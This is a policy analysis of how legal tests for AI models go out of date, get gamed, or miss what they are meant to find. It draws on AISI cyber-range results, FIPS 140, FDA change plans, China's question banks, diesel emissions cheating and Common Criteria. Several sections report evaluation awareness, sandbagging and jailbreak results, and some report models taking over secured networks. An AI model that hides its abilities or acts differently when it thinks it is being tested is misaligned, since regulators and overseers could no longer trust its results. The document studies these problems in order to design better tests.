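The institute had meanwhile begun building harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has three separate administrative zones, stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier networks, no deliberately planted weaknesses. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of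 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said they had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe the public products.
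- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack and responding to it.
- One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in setting up the router let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

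The last of these matters most because it removed an intended step of the problem. The models still had to do original security research to get further, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. So the result remains strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it doesn't show that the models could have taken over the network as designed. A research institute can publish such a mistake alongside the result and correct the network before the next test. If the network were part of a standard, a developer whose model failed could challenge the verdict, and laboratories might have to keep using the faulty version until a committee replaced it.

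The table puts the two histories side by side.

| Months since the request | European standards | UK hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (May 2023) | Commission requests the standards | Institute starts tracking hacking abilities later that year |
| 23 (April 2025) | First deadline passes | Until now, no model has completed an expert-level task |
| 29 (October 2025) | Fast-track measures; first draft goes to enquiry | |
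| 35 (April 2026) | | First takeover of The Last Ones |
| 36 (May 2026) | | First takeover of Cooling Tower |
| 37 (June 2026) | Approval vote on EN 18286 closes | |
| 41 (October 2026) | Commission cites EN 18286 | |
| 42 (November 2026) | | Institute tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |

### How often a fixed test would have fallen behind

Suppose a committee had started in May 2023 and chosen hacking tasks at the institute's expert level. Models began to complete such tasks after about 23 months, and by month 35 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The test would have been becoming less able to distinguish strong models from each other for a year and a half before it took legal effect.

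The committee would have struggled more with the more recent pace. About seven months separate the first takeover of The Last Ones from the tests on Zero Energy. If the hardest available network always lasted seven months, models would beat it about six times in 41 months. That estimate is rough and partly reflects how fast the institute can build networks, since models beat Zero Energy as soon as anyone tested a strong enough one on it.

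The institute's estimates of *time horizons* provide a second way to do this calculation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over 41 months, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 35 and the faster one by about 420, though extending the faster rate that far is speculative because the institute based it only on models released since late 2024. This twelvefold difference is itself a reason not to let a committee predict in advance how hard a test should be.

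The comparison has limits. JTC 21 was writing standards on risk management, datasets and other subjects, and a quality-management standard does not go out of date because a model has learned to break into networks. The committee also had to consult people the standards would affect, whereas the institute can test a model without deciding whether anyone may sell it. Hacking may also be one of the fastest-improving abilities, and tests of practical laboratory skills could stay useful for longer.

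A test that is no longer useful to researchers can still work as a legal threshold. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over The Last Ones. That law would almost certainly, and rightly, cover a model that can take over Zero Energy.

An outdated testing method is a bigger problem because it can produce a false pass. For its time-horizon estimates, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results from different years comparable, but the institute acknowledges that it understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed it. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, which had rarely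 helped before November 2025. A standard written that autumn could have set a budget that was reasonable at the time but too small by the time anyone used it.

Critics are right that fixed tests go out of date quickly, but the effect depends on which part is outdated. If the tasks are too easy, the rule becomes stricter than intended, because eventually every model can complete them and so fails the test. Weak elicitation makes the rule more lenient because it understates what models can do, and nobody can tell this from the pass-or-fail result.

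### When an update cancels the certificate: FIPS 140

US government buyers have used a fixed security test, FIPS 140, for three decades. This federal standard covers *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies must use modules that have passed when they encrypt sensitive information. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to a validation programme run by NIST (the US standards institute) and Canada's cybersecurity agency. Programme officials review the report and issue the certificate.

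NIST published the first version of FIPS 140, its security standard for encryption products, in 1994, the second in 2001 and the third in 2019. The third relies on an international standard from 2012, so part of it was already seven years old when it was published. Encryption changes slowly enough that this delay is tolerable. The backlog caused more trouble, and by 2024 manufacturers often waited more than a year for officials to review a finished laboratory report.

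A certificate applies to a particular version of a module, as under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. If the maker repairs a security flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until it is validated again. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one that it isn't supposed to use, a dilemma NIST itself has described. The validation requirement, which was meant to keep insecure products out, therefore gives agencies a reason to delay security updates.

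The reforms address different parts of the delay. NIST created a shorter process for fixes to publicly known flaws, in which the laboratory retests only what the fix affects. In 2020 it moved the testing of encryption algorithms to an automated system that sends a module inputs and checks its outputs, and it has since been working to automate more of the validation. In 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, adopted a policy in 2025 that lets providers run a patched version of a validated module before the patch has its own certificate.

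Only some of this would carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations. Automation works for encryption because the same message and key should always produce the same known result. Software can also run a hacking test cheaply, but when a model fails, the software can't determine whether a different tool or a larger budget would have let the model succeed.

The FedRAMP policy would be riskier still for AI models. Letting a security patch through early is sensible because it usually makes a cryptographic module safer, but an update to an AI model may make the model more dangerous. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a network that the earlier one could not, although it had the same name and Anthropic had announced no new model. A compliance test would need a faster route for small updates, but a developer would have to show that an update was small before using that route.

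### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The FDA faced this problem when companies began selling medical software that they wanted to keep retraining. A company normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review a set of future changes together with the original device. If a later change follows the plan, the company can make it without another application.

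Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, including what data the company will use for retraining, how it will test the changed software and what test results are good enough. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls the risks.

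For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of lung cancer in scans from two brands of scanner. The plan might allow the company to retrain it for a third brand, provided that it still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a set of new scans. If the retrained version finds 85%, the company can't release it under the plan, because it failed a test the FDA had approved, even though the FDA never sees that version.

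In February 2020, before the law changed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later modifications. By 2025, the agency's list of AI-enabled devices contained more than a thousand, but only a small minority had such a plan.

The FDA's change plans are deliberately limited to specific changes that keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself usually requires going back to the FDA. The law also prevents small changes from accumulating across devices. A rival seeking clearance on the grounds that its device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes made later under the plan. The EU's Code of Practice needs equally plain wording for its safe reference models.

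The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it.

A medical company can list the next scanner it wants to support, but a developer training a larger general-purpose model can't predict what abilities the model will have, which is why dangerous-capability evaluations exist. Approving future models in advance would therefore mean approving unknown abilities. Regulators could instead approve changes to the test in advance, specifying how a laboratory may replace tasks, raise budgets and add new tools, and what evidence it must keep.

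### Four ways to update a legal test

The simplest change would be to put the tasks, budgets and pass conditions in a **dated annex** and revise only that, so drafters would not have to reopen old arguments. But the European Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new annex would need its own review and citation. EN 18286 took 12 months from the start of the enquiry to citation, and would have taken seven or eight even without a formal vote and the work on comments. Dated annexes would have been too slow for the UK's hacking tests, but they would suit a test that lasts several years, perhaps one for fraud or for chest X-rays.

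An **expiry date** would at least stop people from relying on an old result by accident. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined had one. A certificate could lapse after a year, or when the developer made a substantial change to the model. The test itself could also expire, but if its replacement were late, there would be pressure to extend the old test, just as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems when the standards for them were late. An expiry clause should therefore specify a fallback, such as the duty in the Code of Practice to follow the state of the art.

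**Keeping the tests outside the standard** would be much faster. The standard would say who may maintain the tests and require developers to use the current version. NIST already does part of this for FIPS 140. It lists approved encryption algorithms and detailed testing requirements in separate publications, which it can revise without replacing the standard. A body like AISI could keep a set of networks in the same way and retire them as needed. In Europe, however, the presumption of conformity rests on a text that the Commission has checked. If an outside body can change the test without the enquiry or the Commission's review, it gains much of the power to decide what complies with the law.

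**Approving the procedure for changing a test** would put some limits on the power to change it. The standard could, for example, require a laboratory to add a harder network within six months once any model has taken over the current one in half its runs. The old network would stay in use as a minimum. The laboratory would have to raise the computing budget until further increases stopped improving the results, or until it reached a published spending limit. It would also rerun a few earlier models on each new version to show developers how much harder the test had become. Developers would lose some certainty, because a model that passed in March might fail in September, but they would still know what could change and who could change it.

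The third and fourth options work best together, since an outside body can move quickly and an approved procedure gives officials something to check. Both need a competent body to run them, which is a demanding requirement given that the Commission attributes its own delays to a shortage of expertise. Neither option helps if no one knows how to do the testing.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

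Laboratories could measure how long a fixed test remains safe to use. They would freeze complete tests at regular intervals, including the tools and computing budgets, and run every new model through both the frozen version and the best current one. They would then count how often a model passes the frozen test but fails the current one. If this almost never happens within three years, a harmonised standard can be updated quickly enough to serve as a minimum. If it happens within six months, even annual revision is too slow, and the law should set duties or a procedure for changing the test, rather than the test itself. AISI already has some of the data, because it runs models under both an old, low budget and a much higher one.

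CEN-CENELEC have said that JTC 21 will begin preparing the next version of each fast-tracked standard immediately after publishing the first. If a second edition reached the Official Journal within a year, that would show that much of the 41 months was spent starting from nothing. If it took three years again, even with the definitions settled and the experts in place, the procedure itself would be the cause of the delay.

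## Published tests and developers who prepare for them

Replacing a test more often also gives developers less time to prepare for it. This matters because a company has to know a legal rule in advance to follow it, and a court has to be able to read it, but a test often reveals most when the people taking it haven't seen the questions. That is why schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

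### How much a regulator has to publish

EU law makes it hard to keep a harmonised standard secret. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on detecting nickel. The Commission refused, mainly on copyright grounds, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice annulled it, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment leaves the copyright intact.

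Publishing the nickel test does it little harm. The standard describes how a laboratory wears down a coated item, such as an earring, before measuring how much nickel it releases. The surest way to pass is to use a coating that lasts, which is what the law is meant to achieve. A published list of 500 questions for a chatbot is different, because a developer can teach the model the answers.

An AI standard could set out the test method and leave the test items unpublished. The method covers the kinds of harm, how testers write and select questions, the scoring and the pass mark. The items are the individual questions, tasks or simulated networks. The Court did not decide whether the public could demand items that a laboratory kept outside the standard. The EU's access rules protect inspections and audits, and that protection might cover the items, but it can also give way to an overriding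 public interest.

### Passing without becoming safer

The simplest way to prepare a model for a published test is to train it on the test's questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, and its developer has trained it on 300 of the 1,000 such questions in a test. If it remembers those 300 perfectly, it will score about 72%. Researchers call training on test questions *contamination*, and it often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text that includes benchmark questions people have posted.

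The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the kind of gap that contamination would produce in the results of DeepSeek's V4 model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed like a model released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it did not pick tests to make DeepSeek look bad. But DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, and CAISI reproduced its score on a public science test. The comparison therefore shows the value of tests the developer didn't choose, but it doesn't establish that anyone trained on the answers.

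In a dangerous-capability evaluation, contamination works against the developer, because a model that has memorised the solution to a hacking task looks more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted to cheat would instead train the model to fail or refuse the tasks in the evaluation.

A developer can also **improve the score without improving the property it stands for**, even without seeing any of the test questions. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a test counts how often a model refuses to help build a bomb, and the developer trains the model to refuse any message containing the word "explosive". The score rises, but the model refuses to help a chemistry teacher who uses the word and still helps an attacker who uses a different one. Keeping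 the questions secret would not prevent this if most of them contained the word.

Finally, the system may **behave differently during the test**. A model managing a company's email might find an executive's password, notice that the company and its staff seem invented, and leave the password alone. This is weak evidence of what it would do in a real company. The difference can arise without anyone intending it, and the developer may not know about it.

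### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main developments of the previous year. According to the report, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

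Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability inside six models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then used that difference to sort genuine chat messages from benchmark questions. Given one of each, the method told them apart more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

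At least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 responses contained no suggestion that the prompt might be a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one. Testers who search a model's output for such suggestions could therefore miss most of the tests it detects internally. However, benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, so the method may partly measure that difference rather than anything like a belief about being tested. All six models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

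Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) sets out the conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about tests in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar on open-weight models and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a possible explanation from Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A regulator therefore can't tell how unreliable a test is from how often models detect it.

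One result complicates the proposal to publish a test's method but keep its items secret. According to the November paper, Deckenbach and colleagues found that models that learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely even when they never mention a test. A published standard is the sort of text that ends up in training data, so a future model might learn from it what an official test looks like, although no one has tested this with a real standard.

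A model that fails a capability test may have held back, which researchers call *sandbagging*, though a success still proves the ability. Testers have some remedies, such as training the model further on similar tasks and rewarding success.

**Behaviour tests** are harder to trust because good conduct is the result testers have reason to doubt, and there is no best performance to elicit. Suppose a model behaves well in all 200 of a test's scenarios. If it treated every one as real, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1.5% of such situations. If it recognised 180 as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 20 count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 14%. Bad conduct can also be ambiguous, since a model may treat an obvious simulation as a game.

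Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 incident, newer models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. A researcher can withhold judgement in such cases, but a compliance test must end in a pass or a fail.

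### China's question banks

China already has numerical pass rates for AI models. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It supports the registration of public chatbots and similar services with the authorities. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, discrimination, infringing copyright and giving unreliable medical information. It contains no test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

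Companies build their own banks of questions, and assessors draw random samples from them.

| What the test measures | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Refusing harmful questions | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
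| Answering acceptable questions | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and gender | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company must update each bank at least monthly. The 90% rate is in the main text, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The limit on refusing acceptable questions is a sensible guard against Goodhart's law, because a model that refuses everything would fail.

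The 90% rate doesn't ensure that a model is safe on each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on a particular risk, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could answer all of the roughly 75 questions on three such risks unsafely and still pass if it did well on the rest.

The standard also encourages companies to prepare for the assessment. One clause suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing the model again. It doesn't require companies to keep those questions separate from the ones in the assessment. A company that writes the monthly updates itself already knows what they contain. Several developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, also helped to draft the standard.

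Officials run their own tests in addition to relying on the companies' tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 that China's internet regulator was putting large batches of questions to companies' models in a mandatory review. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes agencies that now coach models for the official test as tutors prepare students for exams. Coaching could make a model safer in general or only better at this test.

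The authorities don't publish models' scores, so outsiders can only run similar tests. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, gave 20 models 2,303 questions. Most came from a public collection co-written by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is listed first among the standard's drafters. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave acceptable answers 98.0% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 96.8%. But Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, and five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Much of the test therefore seems to measure ordinary safety training, or else the threshold is low. Chinese models were furthest ahead on questions about socialist values and the constitution.

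Cui and colleagues also tried two simple jailbreaks. The stronger one lowered the Chinese models' average from 97% to 91% and the foreign models' from 89% to 61%. This is some evidence that the Chinese models had learned more than a set of stock replies. But the jailbreaks only added instructions before the same questions, so they would not show whether a model had memorised the questions.

Models do less well on other tests. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), all at the telecoms company China Unicom, wrote questions based on the categories in an earlier version of the standard. DeepSeek-R1 refused 94% of the risky questions about political and social values but only 32% of those about discrimination. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar gap, and models from other Chinese developers showed a smaller one in the same direction. The researchers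 classed none of R1's answers as harmful, so it would have got a perfect score on a test that counted harmful answers, despite failing one that counted refusals.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also found that the output of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

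These results fit the idea that developers prepare hardest for political questions in Chinese, where failure would hurt them most. They don't prove it, because foreign models also refuse more political questions in Chinese than in English. To find out what the official test achieves, someone would need to compare each model's official score with its score on new questions about the same 31 risks.

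### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Europe's car-emission rules provide a much longer record of a fixed, published test. Until 2017, a new model drove on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a set pattern of speeds that carmakers knew in advance. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, became much stricter, but diesel cars' emissions on the road fell far less. The table uses averages compiled by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

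| Diesel standard | Start year | Laboratory limit (g/km) | Typical emissions on the road (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 7 |

A similar gap opened for carbon dioxide, which depends on how much fuel a car burns. The ICCT compared official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that real emissions were about 8% higher in 2001, 21% higher in 2010 and 42% higher in 2015. The gap grew over those 15 years even though nearly every car passed the test, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Much of the gap came from legal methods, such as testing with a fully charged battery or fitting a system that switches the engine off when the car stops. Such a system saves fuel on the road too, but it saved more in the test because the car stood still for almost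 a quarter of the time.

Volkswagen went further and wrote software to detect the emissions test. It tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers at set speeds and the driver hardly turns the wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched this pattern and weakened them otherwise. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

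Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. California's regulators then varied their own tests and refused to approve the company's next models until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software. The regulators succeeded because they could depart from the published test and withhold approval.

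The EU added a road test for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A car carries portable emissions instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. Weather and traffic vary between trips, so the law at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times. Diesel cars approved under these rules emit much less on the road than the first Euro 6 models did. The test still covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and manufacturers have less reason to keep emissions low outside them.

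Carbon dioxide is a useful comparison because its official figure still comes from a laboratory test. A more realistic test began replacing the old one in 2017 and narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions, but the gap then began to widen again. The ICCT found that for new cars in Germany it grew from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2022.

A car maker that wants its cars to detect an emissions test has to write software to do so, and investigators can look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably tell by inspecting the model whether it has. The history of emissions testing is therefore better evidence about how companies respond to published tests than about how AI models do.

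### What the remedies cost

Keeping test items secret prevents a developer from training on them, but it also makes an unfair result hard to challenge, because the company can't point out a wrong answer key. A regulator could publish practice questions, release retired items and let an independent reviewer inspect disputed ones. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because they receive every question. Large companies that take the test often would learn more about it than small ones, so the rule would need to limit retakes. A second laboratory also needs the items to repeat a test, which creates another way for them to leak.

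Random sampling barely reduces repeatability if the sample is large. Suppose a laboratory draws 1,000 questions from a very large bank and the pass mark is 90%. A model that would give safe answers to 92% of the bank passes about 99% of the time, and one that would give safe answers to 91% passes about 88% of the time. Sampling doesn't help if a developer can train on the whole bank, which is easy with 2,000 questions. It works better when software can generate endless variations, as it can for some hacking tasks, or when the test is a car journey that no one can rehearse exactly.

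**Rotating the test** may be unfair in a different way, because this year's questions may be harder than last year's. Exam boards adjust for this by estimating the difficulty of each question, and CAISI used the same approach to compare 35 models across 16 benchmarks. This method gives each model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). A model has a 50% chance if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. A laboratory could estimate the difficulty of new questions by running earlier models on them, then set the pass mark on the ability scale instead of as a percentage. But the formula assumes that a single ability explains success within a test. This may be reasonable for hacking, but it is doubtful for refusing harmful requests, given how differently DeepSeek-R1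 treated politics and discrimination.

None of these three remedies deals with a model that recognises tests in general. New questions written in the same style may be just as easy to recognise as old ones.

**Checks after release** come closest to solving that problem, because they can measure the real use that the test is supposed to predict. EU countries must now test some cars already on sale, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. New cars also record their own fuel use. The Commission found from those records that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because owners charged them less than the official method assumed.

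An AI developer could similarly measure how often its model misbehaves in real conversations and report the rate to a regulator. This would intrude on users' privacy, and two developers with different customers would get different rates for identical models. The regulator would need to allow a wide margin, as regulators did for cars on the road, and accept that some harm would happen before the check. That may be tolerable for biased answers but not for help with a biological weapon, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. For the most severe harms, testers therefore still have to look for dangerous abilities before release. If they get the model to show one, that is at least convincing evidence that the model has it.

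### Measuring the gap

A laboratory could check for contamination and the effects of Goodhart's law by writing new items to the published method every six months and giving models both the old and the new sets. If scores on the two sets stay within the pass mark's margin of error for two or three years, a regulator can publish the items and gain the fairness of an open test. If the scores diverge within months, the regulator has to keep the items secret or generate new ones for each test. To check for Goodhart's law, the laboratory may also need to compare scores on items that different people write in a different style, since a narrow trick could work on everything the original team writes.

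Checking for evaluation awareness requires comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Researchers would choose a kind of misconduct common enough to count, such as claiming to have finished a task the model had abandoned, and measure its rate in the official test and in a sample of real work. A small, stable gap between the two rates over several generations of models would justify a legal pass mark for that behaviour. The ICCT could make this comparison for cars because drivers had shared their own fuel records. Records of how people use AI models mostly belong to the developers, so a regulator would need a legal right to sample them.

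## Adversarial effort: whether assessors search as hard as attackers

Even a test that developers can't rehearse reveals little if assessors don't search hard for weaknesses. A thief or a hostile state keeps looking until it finds a weakness worth exploiting or an easier target, whereas an assessor has a budget, a deadline and usually a client who hopes for a clean report. IT security certifiers have tried for decades to make assessors search as hard as attackers by specifying how strong an attacker a product must resist.

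### How Common Criteria grades attackers

Under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying IT products, a laboratory checks a product against a *security target* rather than judging whether it is secure in general. The product's maker writes the security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats, and under what assumptions about how customers will use it. This document often follows a *protection profile*, a template for a whole class of products such as smart-card chips.

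The maker also decides how deep the check goes. The Common Criteria (2022) standard defines seven assurance levels. At each higher level, the evaluators learn more about the product and have to imagine a stronger attacker.

| Level | What the evaluators work from, in addition to the level below | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a description of its interfaces | None specified; evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses |
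| 2 | A basic design and the maker's own test results | Basic |
| 3 | A fuller design and controls on the place of development | Basic |
| 4 | The implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Partly formalised design documents | Moderate |
| 6 | A mathematical model of some security rules | High |
| 7 | A mathematical description of the overall design | High |

Evaluators grade an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. This method is more precise than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets AI developers describe the people who might misuse their models.

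Such a grade also limits the evaluators' search. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, explains that evaluators tend to disregard attacks two or more categories above the level they are testing. At the basic level, they report a remaining weakness if an enhanced-basic attacker could exploit it, but not if exploiting it would take a moderate attacker.

The 2022 edition added another limit, *exact conformance*. If a maker claims exact conformance to a protection profile, the evaluation may not go beyond that claim. This makes certificates easier to compare, but an evaluator who suspects a fault outside the listed requirements has no mandate to pursue it.

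The sponsor of an evaluation, typically the developer, appoints the laboratory, as the consultancy Rycombe Consulting tells prospective clients. The sponsor also pays for the evaluation. The laboratory needs a licence from a national scheme, and a certification body supervises its work and issues the certificate. European laboratories had produced 1,864 certificates by November 2017, at about 150 a year, according to *Overview of ICT certification laboratories* (2018) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

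ENISA describes a typical evaluation as a "ping-pong run" between the laboratory and the maker. When evaluators find a fault, the maker can usually fix it and continue, so a finding more often adds delay and expense than prevents certification.

### A flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

Infineon makes *secure elements*, chips designed to protect secret keys even if the device is stolen. They are common in passports, computers and YubiKeys, the small devices people use to log in to websites. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a flaw in the encryption software Infineon supplies with these chips. Someone who opened a device and recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes could later calculate a secret key and clone the device.

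Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure elements. NinjaLab did not have Infineon's source code, so it bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip and used it to work out how the software behaved. The project began in early 2022 and had long pauses. After an attempt failed in 2023, Roche closed the project, apparently for good, but reopened it in early 2024. The attack worked on the smart card in March and on a YubiKey two weeks later.

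Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. During that time, laboratories that could read the source code evaluated the chips and the vulnerable software about 80 times at the two highest grades of vulnerability analysis.

If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all 80 would miss it would have been less than 2%. So the chance was probably lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. They clearly weren't fully independent, because the 77 certification reports Roche counted cover only 19 chip models. When BSI (2025), Germany's federal office for information security, recertified one family of Infineon chips, it reused some results from the previous year's evaluation. The new work concentrated on changes to the methodology and the manuals, and on penetration tests. Reusing results saves money, but an early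 oversight can then go unnoticed through many later certifications.

Part of the explanation is that, as far as Roche knew, no one had shown that this standard method of calculation could leak secrets in this way, and an earlier paper had described it as safe. BSI's report lists a confidential catalogue of attack methods among the guidance its evaluators used. Such a catalogue helps laboratories apply known attacks consistently, but it can't include undiscovered ones.

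Repeating the attack was much easier than finding it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks using Roche's publication. Skilled testers could therefore carry out the attack once they knew where to look. The laboratories probably lacked a reason to keep investigating an apparently safe calculation after early attempts had failed.

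EUCLEAK doesn't prove that certification made anyone search less. Outsiders can't count the flaws laboratories caught during those evaluations, because the technical reports are confidential and makers fix faults before the certificate is issued. The attack also requires physical possession of the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill, and NinjaLab still advises people to use an affected YubiKey rather than no security key. But the case does show that a high grade, access to source code and many repeated evaluations can't replace someone determined to find a fault.

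### What happened to the certificates

NinjaLab told Infineon, Yubico (the maker of YubiKeys) and the French and German authorities about the flaw in April 2024, and published it in September. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were vulnerable, but it developed a patch and offered NinjaLab a repaired chip to examine. NinjaLab declined because it couldn't verify the repair without the source code, and left that job to the licensed laboratories.

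Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's software with its own, which new keys contained from May 2024. Older keys can't be updated. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate and says the company has no programme to replace affected keys. The German technology site heise online reported in *Yubikey cloning attack* that Yubico was refusing individual customers' requests for an exchange. The article also includes BSI's assurance that German identity documents are safe because they don't combine Infineon's chips with its encryption software.

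Other companies disclosed less. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirmed that one of its security keys was affected, but the German consultancy Secorvo (2024) noted in November that most makers of possibly affected products had not said whether theirs were. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI's position was that manufacturers inform their own customers where necessary. There might be several companies between a person with a vulnerable device and anyone with that duty.

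BSI soon certified three patched versions of Infineon's *trusted platform modules*, chips that help protect a computer when it starts. In a March 2025 conference update, Roche (2025) listed nine new certificates for other chips with a vulnerable version of the software, and said Infineon had still made no public statement.

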